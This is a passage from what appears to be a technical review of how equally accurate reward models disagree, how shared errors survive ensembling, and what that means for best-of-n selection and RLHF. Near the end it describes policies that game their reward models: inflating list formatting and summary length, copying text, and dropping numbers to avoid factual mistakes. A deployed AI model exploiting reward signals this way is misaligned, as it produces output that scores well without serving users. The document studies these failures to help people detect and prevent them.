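Public reward models can also be compared with the opinions of particular groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on PRISM and on OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from US opinion surveys and answers from 60 demographic groups. For each question, the reward model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores to probabilities with the exponential formula used in the Bradley-Terry model. Elle then compared these probabilities with the shares of people who chose each option, using a measure on which a perfect match scores 1.

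The reward models' overall alignment with PRISM participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But on OpinionQA the models largely agreed about which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and low for ethnic groups (0.3). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

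The differences between models may be partly an artefact of scale. If people split 60–40 between two options, a reward model that scores them 0.4 apart matches that split almost perfectly, while one that scores them 4 apart implies a 98–2 split and looks badly misaligned. Both would pick the same option in best-of-n. Scale could also affect the ranking of groups, because a reward model with small gaps will match any group whose opinions are evenly divided. Most of the data date from 2024. The seven models also differ in size and starting model as well as in preference data, so the study can't show that the annotators caused the differences.

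Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt. This had very little effect, and most models matched the group better without it.

Reward models respond more to a direct statement of what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each task has four responses that differ in style, such as formality or technical depth, and four prompts, each written to make a different response the best one. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

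Among 24 reward models, the highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest accuracy at choosing among all four responses was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. A large language model asked to rank the four responses achieved this, but it gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 16% of the time. A standard reward model with 8 billion parameters was almost as accurate (49.16%) and far more consistent (58%).

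Language models wrote all the prompts and responses in RMGAP, so results with real users may differ. The benchmark measures whether one reward model can adapt to a stated preference, not whether two models agree, so two models could each succeed half the time but fail on entirely different prompts.

### Missing knowledge and conflicting values

More data reduces disagreement that comes from missing knowledge, but not disagreement that comes from people wanting different things. Suppose 60% of users prefer response a and 40% prefer response b. A sample of ten votes has a majority for b about 17% of the time, so reward models trained on separate small samples will sometimes disagree. With 1,000 votes in each sample, the models practically never disagree for this reason. Two users picked at random still disagree 48% of the time, however many votes the developer collects.

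Reward models can thus agree completely even when the users they were trained on disagree. With enough data, every Bradley-Terry model trained on these users scores response a above response b by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the optimized policy produces response a 60% of the time at λ = 1, matching the share of users who prefer it. At λ = 0.05 it produces response a 99.97% of the time, and the 40% of users who prefer response b almost never get it.

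Much disagreement fits neither description. When a prompt has two valid readings, annotators may share the same values but not know which reading the user meant. Collecting more votes won't settle that, but asking the user a clarifying question might. Some disagreements about length and complexity are probably of this kind too, since a beginner and an expert may each be right about the explanation they need.

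Random labelling errors and conflicting values affect preference data differently. If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, a response that people prefer with probability q wins with probability (1 − e)q + e(1 − q). With q = 0.9 and e = 0.3, this is 0.66, so the preferred response still wins. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. The flips mainly moved predicted probabilities towards 0.5. A group with different values can reverse which response is preferred on particular kinds of prompts, and collecting more votes from that group makes the reversal more certain.

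The most direct way to tell noise from conflict is to have several people label each pair and ask them again later. If one person's answers keep changing, that is noise, while stable answers that differ between people suggest a conflict or different readings of the prompt. *Hummer* (2024) proposes a test that needs no new labels. It trains a reward model on all the data, trains separate copies further on one kind of preference each, such as helpfulness, and measures how far each copy's accuracy falls on the other kinds. A large fall suggests conflict, although the further training may just have erased some of what the copy had learned.

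### One reward model or several

A developer who finds a real conflict has to decide how to combine the preferences. Suppose two groups score three responses as follows.

| Response | Group 1 (60% of users) | Group 2 (40% of users) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Detailed | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Brief, with details at the end | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Averaging scores across users selects the third response. Pooling everyone's comparisons selects the brief one, which beats each alternative 60–40 if people always pick the response they score higher. If Group 1 grows to 80% of users, averaging also selects the brief response, while a rule that maximizes the lower of the two groups' scores still selects the third. Averaging also assumes that a one-point difference in score matters equally to both groups, which can't be established from comparisons. Preference data can't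 determine which rule is right, because the rules differ in how much weight they give each group.

There is a good case for training one reward model anyway. Most products need a default answer for users whose preferences are unknown, and annotators reward broadly similar traits across datasets. Pooling the datasets gives the model more data on these shared preferences, and in experiments by Zeng and colleagues it reduced accuracy only slightly when the starting model was large enough. Separate models can also learn accidents of data collection, such as a preference for one chatbot's style, which may then be mistaken for a group's values. However, pooling made the reward models' confidence less reliable. With the 7-billion-parameter starting model, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy rose from 0.033 to 0.057.

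Keeping separate scores matters most when optimization is strong and groups want different things, because optimizing a single score then turns a modest majority preference into a nearly fixed policy. Separate scores let a developer see the conflict and try different weights without retraining. They don't have to come from entirely separate models. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trained a reward model with 20 specialized scorers, called experts, on a public collection of about 700,000 comparisons, and the model kept strong overall accuracy. But the experts specialized mainly by topic, with one handling requests for advice on personal, professional or academic problems, so having several scorers doesn't guarantee that each represents a different group.

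Pooling makes sense when disagreements are random errors, and for datasets whose annotators had similar instructions and made similar choices. Where instructions differed or groups consistently disagree, keeping separate scores is the safer default. A developer can combine separate scores later under any rule, but can't recover each group's preferences from a reward model trained on their pooled votes.

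## Whether disagreement concentrates where it matters

Disagreement between equally accurate reward models matters most when it falls on the responses that optimization favours, or on prompts about safety, medicine or politics. There is good evidence that optimization exposes disagreement, but the evidence about high-stakes topics is thin, and much of what researchers have found changes when they reword the prompts.

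### Why the winning score is usually too high

A reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring of n responses tends to be good, but the reward model also tends to overrate it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

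Suppose the quality of the responses to a prompt and the errors in their scores follow independent bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Errors then account for 20% of the variance in scores and, on average, 20% of the winner's lead over a typical response. In best-of-16, the winner scores an average of 1.97 points above a typical response, with 1.58 points from quality and 0.39 from error. In best-of-1,000, it scores 3.62 points above, and the error grows to 0.72.

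A second reward model with equally large but independent errors has no reason to overrate the same response. In best-of-16 it gives the first model's winner 1.58 points on average and its own winner 1.97, so the cross-regret is 0.39. If the two models share half of their error variance, the cross-regret falls to 0.20, although each model still overrates its own winner by 0.39. In general, for scores that follow bell curves with the same spread,

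cross-regret = (1 − ρ) · s · m(n).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores for responses to the same prompt, and s is the standard deviation of those scores. m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. The winner's average gain in score is s · m(n), and cross-regret in this model is always 1 − ρ times that gain, so both grow with n in the same proportion. If cross-regret grows faster than the gain, the reward models disagree more about high-scoring responses than about ordinary ones.

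Afrin and Shihab prove a more general bound, which requires only that extreme errors be no more common than under a bell curve. Apart from any prompt constant, the winner's average overestimate is at most √(2v · log n), where v measures the size of the errors. The average loss of quality, compared with the best response in the sample, is at most twice that. If the winner is worse than another response, its error must exceed the other's by at least the difference in quality, or it wouldn't have won. The loss therefore can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest of the n errors. The bound is loose, since the actual loss never exceeded 12% of it in 120 simulated settings.

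Average quality may also start to fall as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that it changes direction at most once. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it also requires expected quality to change direction at most once as the reward model's score increases. Without that condition, average quality can rise, fall and rise again.

The same theorem applies if a second reward model replaces true quality. While the second model's average score is still rising, selection improves responses by both models' scores, even though the models rank different responses highest. Once that average starts to fall, further optimization raises the first model's score and lowers the second's, which is a more serious disagreement.

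### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Most later work on this question cites an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. The five versions differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each version as a reward model five times per task, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying helpfully in a conversation (Helpfulness), and judging whether a news summary is faithful to its article (XSum/NLI).

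The table gives the mean accuracy of the 25 models on held-out data, in percent, with the standard deviation across models.

| Task | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 71.4 ± 0.8 |
| Helpfulness | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.6 |
| XSum/NLI | 86.7 ± 0.9 | 88.3 ± 1.2 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

These figures give a developer almost no grounds for choosing one of the 25 models over another. In best-of-n, however, the models often chose different responses. The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which two reward models chose different responses, for pairs from the same pretraining run and pairs from different runs.

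| Task and size | Same run, n = 2 | Same run, n = 16 | Different runs, n = 2 | Different runs, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 9.6 | 30.5 | 18.9 | 55.3 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 11.4 | 34.9 | 22.0 | 60.6 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 14.1 | 43.3 | 21.9 | 60.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 11.5 | 38.0 | 19.5 | 59.4 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 12.6 | 42.1 | 19.0 | 58.7 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 14.0 | 45.3 | 18.8 | 56.4 |

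At n = 64, the largest TL;DR models from different runs disagreed on 73.8% of prompts. As the reward models got bigger, disagreement between runs stayed about the same and disagreement within a run grew, even though accuracy improved.

The percentages rise with n partly because there are more responses to choose from. To see whether the models disagree more about the best responses, we need to know how much lower a model scores another model's winner than its own. Eisenstein and colleagues had the reward models score each other's winners. These are the average scores for the largest TL;DR models.

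| n | Scored by the model that chose | By others from the same run | By models from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

These scores are averages over many pairs of models, so subtracting the last column from the first gives the average cross-regret between different runs. It is 0.43 at n = 16 and 0.53 at n = 64. At every n from 2 to 64, it is 24% of the gain in score since n = 1, as the bell-curve formula predicts for a correlation of 0.76. The same correlation implies that two models should order 22.5% of pairs differently, and they ordered 21.9% differently.

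The results for the other sizes and for Helpfulness are similar. Cross-regret at the largest n was between 19% and 26% of the gain, less than four percentage points higher than at n = 2. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to optimization moving the responses away from the training data. For best-of-n, their figures fit a simpler explanation, that selection exposes disagreement that already existed among ordinary responses and adds very little to it. At every step up to n = 64, selection also improved the responses on average according to the reward models that weren't used to choose them.

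### Reinforcement learning goes further

Best-of-64 only chooses among responses that the original policy produces fairly often. Reinforcement learning can make the policy write responses it almost never wrote before, and neither the formula nor the bound covers that case well. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new response stay as small as before. They say this condition can fail when a policy trains against the reward model.

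Eisenstein and colleagues tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning on TL;DR. Every 2,000 training steps, they drew five summaries per prompt from the policy and computed the rank correlation between reward models. The correlation fell during training, and fell most when λ was low. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed less than those from the same run.

This is evidence that optimization increases disagreement, but rank correlation can also fall for a harmless reason. A heavily optimized policy may write five summaries that are all about equally good, so small errors can reorder them. In the bell-curve example, halving the standard deviation of quality from 1 to 0.5 lowers the correlation between the two models from 0.8 to 0.5, even though their errors are no larger. Choosing the wrong summary would also lose less quality.

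Better evidence comes from the scores that a larger T5 reward model, fine-tuned on the same comparisons, gave to the optimized policies. On Helpfulness, policies trained on the smallest reward models scored 1.43 at λ = 0.1, 1.03 at λ = 0.05 and −0.35 at λ = 0.025. The larger model therefore rated strong optimization as harmful, which never happened in the best-of-n experiments. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the score kept rising to 2.32 at λ = 0.025 and fell only slightly, to 2.25, at λ = 0.01.

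The reward models in these comparisons aren't equally plausible. The larger model was 71.5% accurate on Helpfulness and the smallest ones averaged 66.7%, so a developer would use the larger one. A more informative comparison would have had the 25 models of each size score one another's trained policies, as they did for best-of-n.

Eisenstein and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset and optimized a policy for one of them. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models were built on language models pretrained on the same data, so the experiment may have understated the disagreement.

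T5 is several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the five-by-five design with a current language model. Pretraining five large models that differ only in their seed would be very expensive. In the nearest recent check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's retraining experiment, 15% to 19% of response pairs changed order, compared with 10% to 14% between models from the same T5 pretraining run. Such disagreement evidently persists, but there is no comparable recent measurement of how it changes during reinforcement learning.

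### Comparing topics directly

Showing that reward models disagree more about safety than about recipes requires scores from the same models on both topics. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) comes closest, reporting the variance across ten reward models for each category of the RewardBench benchmark. These appear to be the same ten as in their 2025 paper, where the models share a frozen language model and differ only in their output layers.

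| Category | Median variance of a response's score | Median variance of the gap between two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

In the left column, which uses raw scores that include prompt constants, the models appear to disagree most on Safety. In the right column, where those constants cancel, they disagree most on Chat, followed by Safety.

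As in the 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues don't report the average gaps or the rate of reversals, so models could still disagree most about decisions in the category with the least variance. For example, if the average gap were 3 points in Chat and 0.05 points in Reasoning, fewer than 1% of models would reverse a typical Chat pair, but 31% would reverse a typical Reasoning pair.

On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based and Qwen-based models trained on the same combined preferences differed about as much on math as on safety, which gives no reason to think their disagreement concentrates on safety.

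### An audit of safety, ethics and stereotypes

The most detailed evidence on sensitive topics comes from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026). The paper turns existing tests of safety, moral judgment and social bias into pairs of responses and runs 27 models on them. Most of the analysis covers five public reward models that have 7 to 70 billion parameters and score well on RewardBench.

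The audit doesn't report how often two reward models chose differently, but the accuracies set upper and lower limits on that rate, as they did for models trained on different datasets. The table gives these limits for the least and most accurate of the five models in each category of the safety test.

| Safety category | Pairs | Lowest and highest accuracy | Possible disagreement between the two |
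|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 161 | 76.4%, 85.7% | 9% to 38% |
| System risks | 225 | 77.8%, 90.2% | 12% to 32% |
| Malicious use | 280 | 81.8%, 92.5% | 11% to 26% |
| Societal risks | 243 | 81.1%, 93.4% | 12% to 26% |
| Information hazards | 274 | 90.5%, 96.4% | 6% to 13% |

Discrimination was the hardest category for four of the five models and leaves the most room for disagreement, while information hazards, such as leaked personal data, leave the least. But the ranges of possible disagreement overlap, so accuracy alone doesn't show which category has the most disagreement.

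Two reward models in the wider pool, InternLM2-20B and ArmoRM-8B, had accuracies of 71.2% and 84.8% on the safety test, so they must have chosen differently on at least 13.6% of pairs. A developer could easily regard them as interchangeable based on their RewardBench scores, which are 90.6 and 90.5.

#### How much the wording of the prompt matters

In the ethics test, the five models did well on questions about duty, justice and character, but some did no better than chance at everyday moral judgment and at picking the more pleasant of two situations. The models also seemed to disagree sharply, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that much of this disagreement came from how they had posed the questions.

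The original prompt for everyday moral judgment was a fixed question asking whether an action is morally acceptable, but the two "responses" were descriptions of actions, which don't answer that question. About half of the pairs also combined two unrelated stories. The researchers rebuilt the pairs from near-identical short descriptions and tried a second prompt, which asked for a description of a morally acceptable action.

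On the rebuilt pairs with the original prompt, INF-ORM-70B was right 39.4% of the time and InternLM2-7B 89.3%, so they disagreed on at least 49.9% of the pairs. When only the prompt was changed, their accuracies were 99.6% and 97.3%, so they disagreed on at most about 3%. Anyone who had measured disagreement only with the first prompt would have reported a deep conflict over ethics, even though the two models agreed on almost every pair with the second.

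The new wording also raised accuracy on the question about pleasant situations from 42–59% to 69–79%. Accuracy on long Reddit posts about moral dilemmas stayed near chance with either prompt, so the posts themselves seem to be hard for reward models.

#### Stereotypes and gender

In the StereoSet test, a reward model chooses between a sentence that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The five models chose the contradicting sentence in 33% to 48% of pairs about gender, 39% to 52% about professions, 50% to 67% about race and 54% to 67% about religion. The spread between models is similar for all four categories, so disagreement isn't clearly concentrated in any one.

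These results also depended on the prompt's wording. InternLM2-7B accounted for most of the spread. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text, the spread across all StereoSet pairs shrank from 15 percentage points to 6.

The reward models disagreed more in WinoGender, where paired sentences about someone at work differ only in the pronoun, as in "The technician told the customer that she could pay with cash." Skywork-8B preferred "she" to "he" in 27% of pairs and Eurus-RM-7B in 65%, so they must have chosen differently on at least 38%. An explicit instruction to complete the sentence reduced this minimum to 30%. Since the disagreement persists with both prompts, it is the best evidence in the audit that public reward models make different choices on a socially sensitive matter. A developer couldn't have predicted it from RewardBench scores, which had no significant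 correlation with gender preference across 24 models.

Part of the disagreement on individual sentences is numerical noise. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical WinoGender inputs with a different batch size, which should make no difference, between 2% and 20% of the choices changed, depending on the model. On StereoSet, at most 4.3% changed. Random flips like these could explain a difference of a few points between two models, but they can't explain why two models lean in opposite directions, because they would push each model towards choosing "she" half the time.

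Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that gender preference depends largely on the individual training run. That goes beyond their evidence, because the five models differ in size, starting model, data and training method. Testing the claim would require retraining one of the models with several seeds.

The audit also lacks a comparison set of ordinary prompts. It can show that reward models disagree about pronouns or discrimination, but not that they disagree more about these topics than about travel advice.

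### Politics and refusals

The evidence on political questions has the same gap, because Elle's study of opinion surveys included no uncontroversial questions for comparison. The reward models broadly agreed about which groups they matched best, but they hardly agreed at all on whether they were closer to US citizens or non-citizens (rank correlation 0.05). Elle also found that stereotypes were inconsistent across the models.

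*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared chat models' answers on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, with their answers on uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. The models were more consistent on the uncontroversial topics. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. But this measures whether one model agrees with itself, and two reward models could each be perfectly consistent while favouring opposite answers.

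*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined scenarios on which language models gave very different responses. On sensitive requests, OpenAI's o3 refused outright much more often than the other models, while Claude models tended to explain why they were declining. Because the researchers selected scenarios with high disagreement, the results can't show how common disagreement is on each topic. A finished language model's behaviour also depends on much more than its reward model.

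No published study appears to have established whether equally accurate reward models disagree more on high-stakes topics than on ordinary ones. They might well disagree more about refusals, since annotators often disagree about them, but the cause may then be conflicting labels, which better reward models wouldn't fix.

### What a decisive test would measure

To settle the question, a test would have to measure cross-regret separately for each topic and at several strengths of optimization. It would also have to separate disagreement between reward models from disagreement between people, because reward models often pick different winners in close calls even when they are equally good on every topic.

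Suppose people split 90–10 on a typical pair of cooking answers and 70–30 on a typical pair of answers to a borderline safety request. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct score gaps are 2.2 and 0.85. If the gap varies across reward models with a standard deviation of one point on both topics, two models will choose differently on 3% of the cooking pairs and 32% of the safety pairs. The models are equally reliable on both topics in this example, and they disagree more on safety only because people are more evenly split between the safety answers.

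A developer could run the test as follows:

1. Train several reward models from each of at least two starting models, and keep those with similar accuracy on every topic.
2. Write prompts on ordinary and high-stakes topics, each in several wordings, and discard results that depend on the wording.
3. Have at least four people compare the responses to each prompt, and ask some of them again later to see how often they change their minds.
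4. Put the scores on a common scale, fitted separately for each topic, and compute cross-regret for best-of-n at several values of n.
5. Train a policy on each reward model at several values of λ, and have every reward model score every policy.
6. Compare topics using only pairs on which people split to a similar degree.

The developer can also check for label noise by retraining. If each training pair has several votes, the developer can draw one vote at random for every pair, train a reward model on the result, and repeat. If cross-regret on a topic is higher between these models than between models that differ only in seed, the excess comes from conflicting votes.

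Some of the necessary data already exist in two public datasets, HelpSteer2-Disagreements and MultiPref, which have several human judgments per item. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses both to test a reward model that produces a range of scores for each response instead of one. The scores split into more distinct clusters as human disagreement increased. A model like this might help estimate how divided people would be over new responses, but the human judgments themselves are safer for the main comparison.

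The test would need many more prompts than existing audits have. If two reward models pick different winners on 30% of prompts in one topic and 35% in another, the test needs about 1,400 prompts per topic to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The discrimination category in the safety test has 161 prompts.

The results would point to different remedies. If high-stakes topics no longer stand out once the vote splits are matched, the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow. If they still stand out, but cross-regret stays a constant share of the gain as n grows, the reward models need more or better data on those topics. If the share rises with n, the models disagree most about unusual responses, and the developer should collect labels on the optimized policies' own responses.

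Best-of-n takes little compute, since every reward model can score the same set of responses. Reinforcement learning takes far more, because six reward models at four values of λ would mean 24 training runs. It makes sense to run best-of-n on all topics first, then train policies on only a few reward models and score those policies on every topic, including those where best-of-n showed little disagreement.

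## What agreement between reward models cannot show

If such a test found almost no cross-regret on medical questions, a developer still wouldn't know whether the reward models were right. They might all score good advice highly or all overrate the same bad advice. Cross-regret would be close to zero in both cases because it compares reward models only with one another. Every other measure of disagreement has the same limitation.

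### Where a shared error goes

Afrin and Shihab explain the problem by splitting model j's score for response y to prompt x into three parts:

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y).

Here q is the response's true quality, and b_j is the model's constant offset for the prompt, which doesn't affect which response wins. The error e_j varies between responses, averages zero over them, and is the only term that can lead to a bad choice.

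In the simplest case, each error is the sum of a part c that all the models share and a part u_j that belongs to model j alone. If every model overrates long answers, that error is in c, and if only model 3 overrates exclamation marks, that error is in u_3. Averaging the scores of J models partly cancels the individual errors but leaves c unchanged. Subtracting this average from each score to measure disagreement removes c, so only the individual errors remain. Disagreement therefore cannot reveal the shared error, which is the part that averaging fails to reduce.

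Suppose each model's errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of J errors contains J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

Var(mean error) = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ).

If the models have the same offsets, the expected disagreement (the variance of their scores for one response) is

σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

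The two quantities add up to σ², so for models with a given amount of error, less disagreement means more error in the average. The table shows this for five models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Low disagreement can also mean that the models make small errors. Five models with σ² = 0.1 and uncorrelated errors also have an expected disagreement of 0.08, but the error of their average has a variance of only 0.02, compared with 0.92 in the last row of the table. A developer who sees a disagreement of 0.08 can't tell which of these ensembles produced it.

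### Why the scores cannot reveal it

A more sophisticated analysis of the scores would not help. Suppose three reward models, with their offsets removed, score two responses as follows.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Model 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| True quality if there is no shared error | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| True quality if all three underrate a by 1 and overrate b by 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

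The scores fit the last two rows equally well, even though b is the better response in one and the worse in the other.

Afrin and Shihab's general proof works the same way. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error. Each score is then

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j,

which is what it was before. Anything a developer could compute from the scores also stays the same, including every measure of disagreement. But the shared error has changed by h, and h could be large enough to reverse any ranking. Adding more prompts or more reward models doesn't get around this. A developer needs either information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave, which the scores alone can't confirm.

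### Nine judges, about two votes

With outside information, a developer can estimate ρ and work out how much an ensemble is worth. The effective number of models is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally reliable. However many models the developer adds, this can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number was

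9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Five judges already provide about 1.96 votes, and even an unlimited number with this correlation would provide only about 2.6.

Kohli also found that when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. They agreed on 319 items, so about 29 of those labels were wrong. A developer who sent only the disputed items to people would have missed all of those errors.

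The result was similar on 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, a task closer to what reward models do. The average correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99. The panel's majority vote was 92.7% accurate. The best single judge reached 95.5%, but a developer would need correct labels to identify that judge.

Part of the measured correlation may come from the labels. If the majority label is wrong or debatable, good judges will appear to make the same mistake. Kohli checked this on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The effective number rose only to 2.67, so ambiguity explains little of the result.

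In that study, Kohli prompted general language models to judge text. Afrin and Shihab tested trained reward models, on a small scale. Four public reward models scored answers from two language models with about half a billion parameters or fewer, and their effective number was about 1.5. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than it seems, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model. They prove that this method can't distinguish random error in the reference from error that all the tested models share. Even if the four models' errors were independent, a reference as noisy as each of them would produce a measured correlation of 0.5 and an effective number of 1.6.

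#### Does variety help?

Combining models from different developers did not remove the correlation between judges in Kohli's test. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. The three most correlated pairs each paired judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same problem across a much larger group. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because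 two accurate models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. Still, the finding gives no reason to expect better models to make more independent errors.

Even when variety lowers the correlation, the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at the rate

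p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of models accept the same false claims. They studied 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers trained on each model's internal activations to tell whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of a second model used as a check therefore matters at least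 as much as its family.

These studies mostly use questions with definite answers. On open-ended judgments, the models may share preferences that people don't have. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal analyses that three people had also graded. The three models agreed with one another far more than the people did, but the highest correlation between any model's ranking and the human ranking was only 0.33. The study is small (60 analyses), but its judges are more recent than Kohli's.

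### Optimization against an error that every model shares

A shared error does the most damage when a developer selects strongly for high scores. The bound on how far the winner of best-of-n is overrated, √(2v · log n), also applies to an ensemble, apart from any offset. If errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's average score. The bound has this form because the chance that one error exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−t²/2v). The largest of n errors therefore tends to be near the t at which n times this chance equals one, and solving for t gives √(2v · log n).

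Adding models lowers v, but never below ρσ². With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, averaging nine models lowers the bound to 68% of a single model's, and averaging infinitely many lowers it to 63%. The bound keeps growing slowly as n increases, and raising n from 16 to about 1,200 would cancel the entire reduction from an infinite ensemble.

In Afrin and Shihab's best test of selection with real models, a language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. The final comparison used 120 of the problems. Selecting answers by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer on 2.8 percentage points more of the problems than using a single reward model did on average, and the winning score overstated quality less. Even so, the averaged score led to a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, although 37%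 had at least one. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The language model answered correctly only 3% of the time, so the test is a poor guide to how stronger systems would behave.

#### Reward hacks that ensembles missed

The clearest examples of shared error under reinforcement learning come from Eisenstein and colleagues. They trained policies on individual reward models and on the average of five that had been pretrained separately, then looked for ways in which the policies' writing had moved far from the preference data. They found five such changes:

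- On Helpfulness, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were in list format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were.
- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a TL;DR summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, where the reward model checks a summary's factual consistency, summaries became much shorter.
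- XSum/NLI summaries also contained fewer numbers, which avoids factual mistakes by leaving out facts.

Individual reward models produced the same changes, and Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the ensemble's members scored them as improvements. The list habit was less uniform than the others, since only three of the five individual models raised it to about 50%, but averaging still didn't prevent it. Counts of lists or characters don't measure how much worse the answers became, but they show that separate pretraining didn't make the reward models differ enough to stop the policy from changing in these ways.

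The preference data slightly favor longer summaries and copying, and optimization exaggerated both tendencies. The data don't similarly favor lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble disagree appropriately about close calls near the training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

#### What an ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a theorem that fits these results. Suppose a developer draws J reward models independently from one source, such as repeated runs of the same training procedure, and optimizes a policy for their average. As J grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy optimized for the source's mean reward. This mean is the true reward if the errors average out to zero across training runs. If the runs share a bias, the mean reward has it too, and the policy's quality approaches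 that of one optimized for the biased reward.

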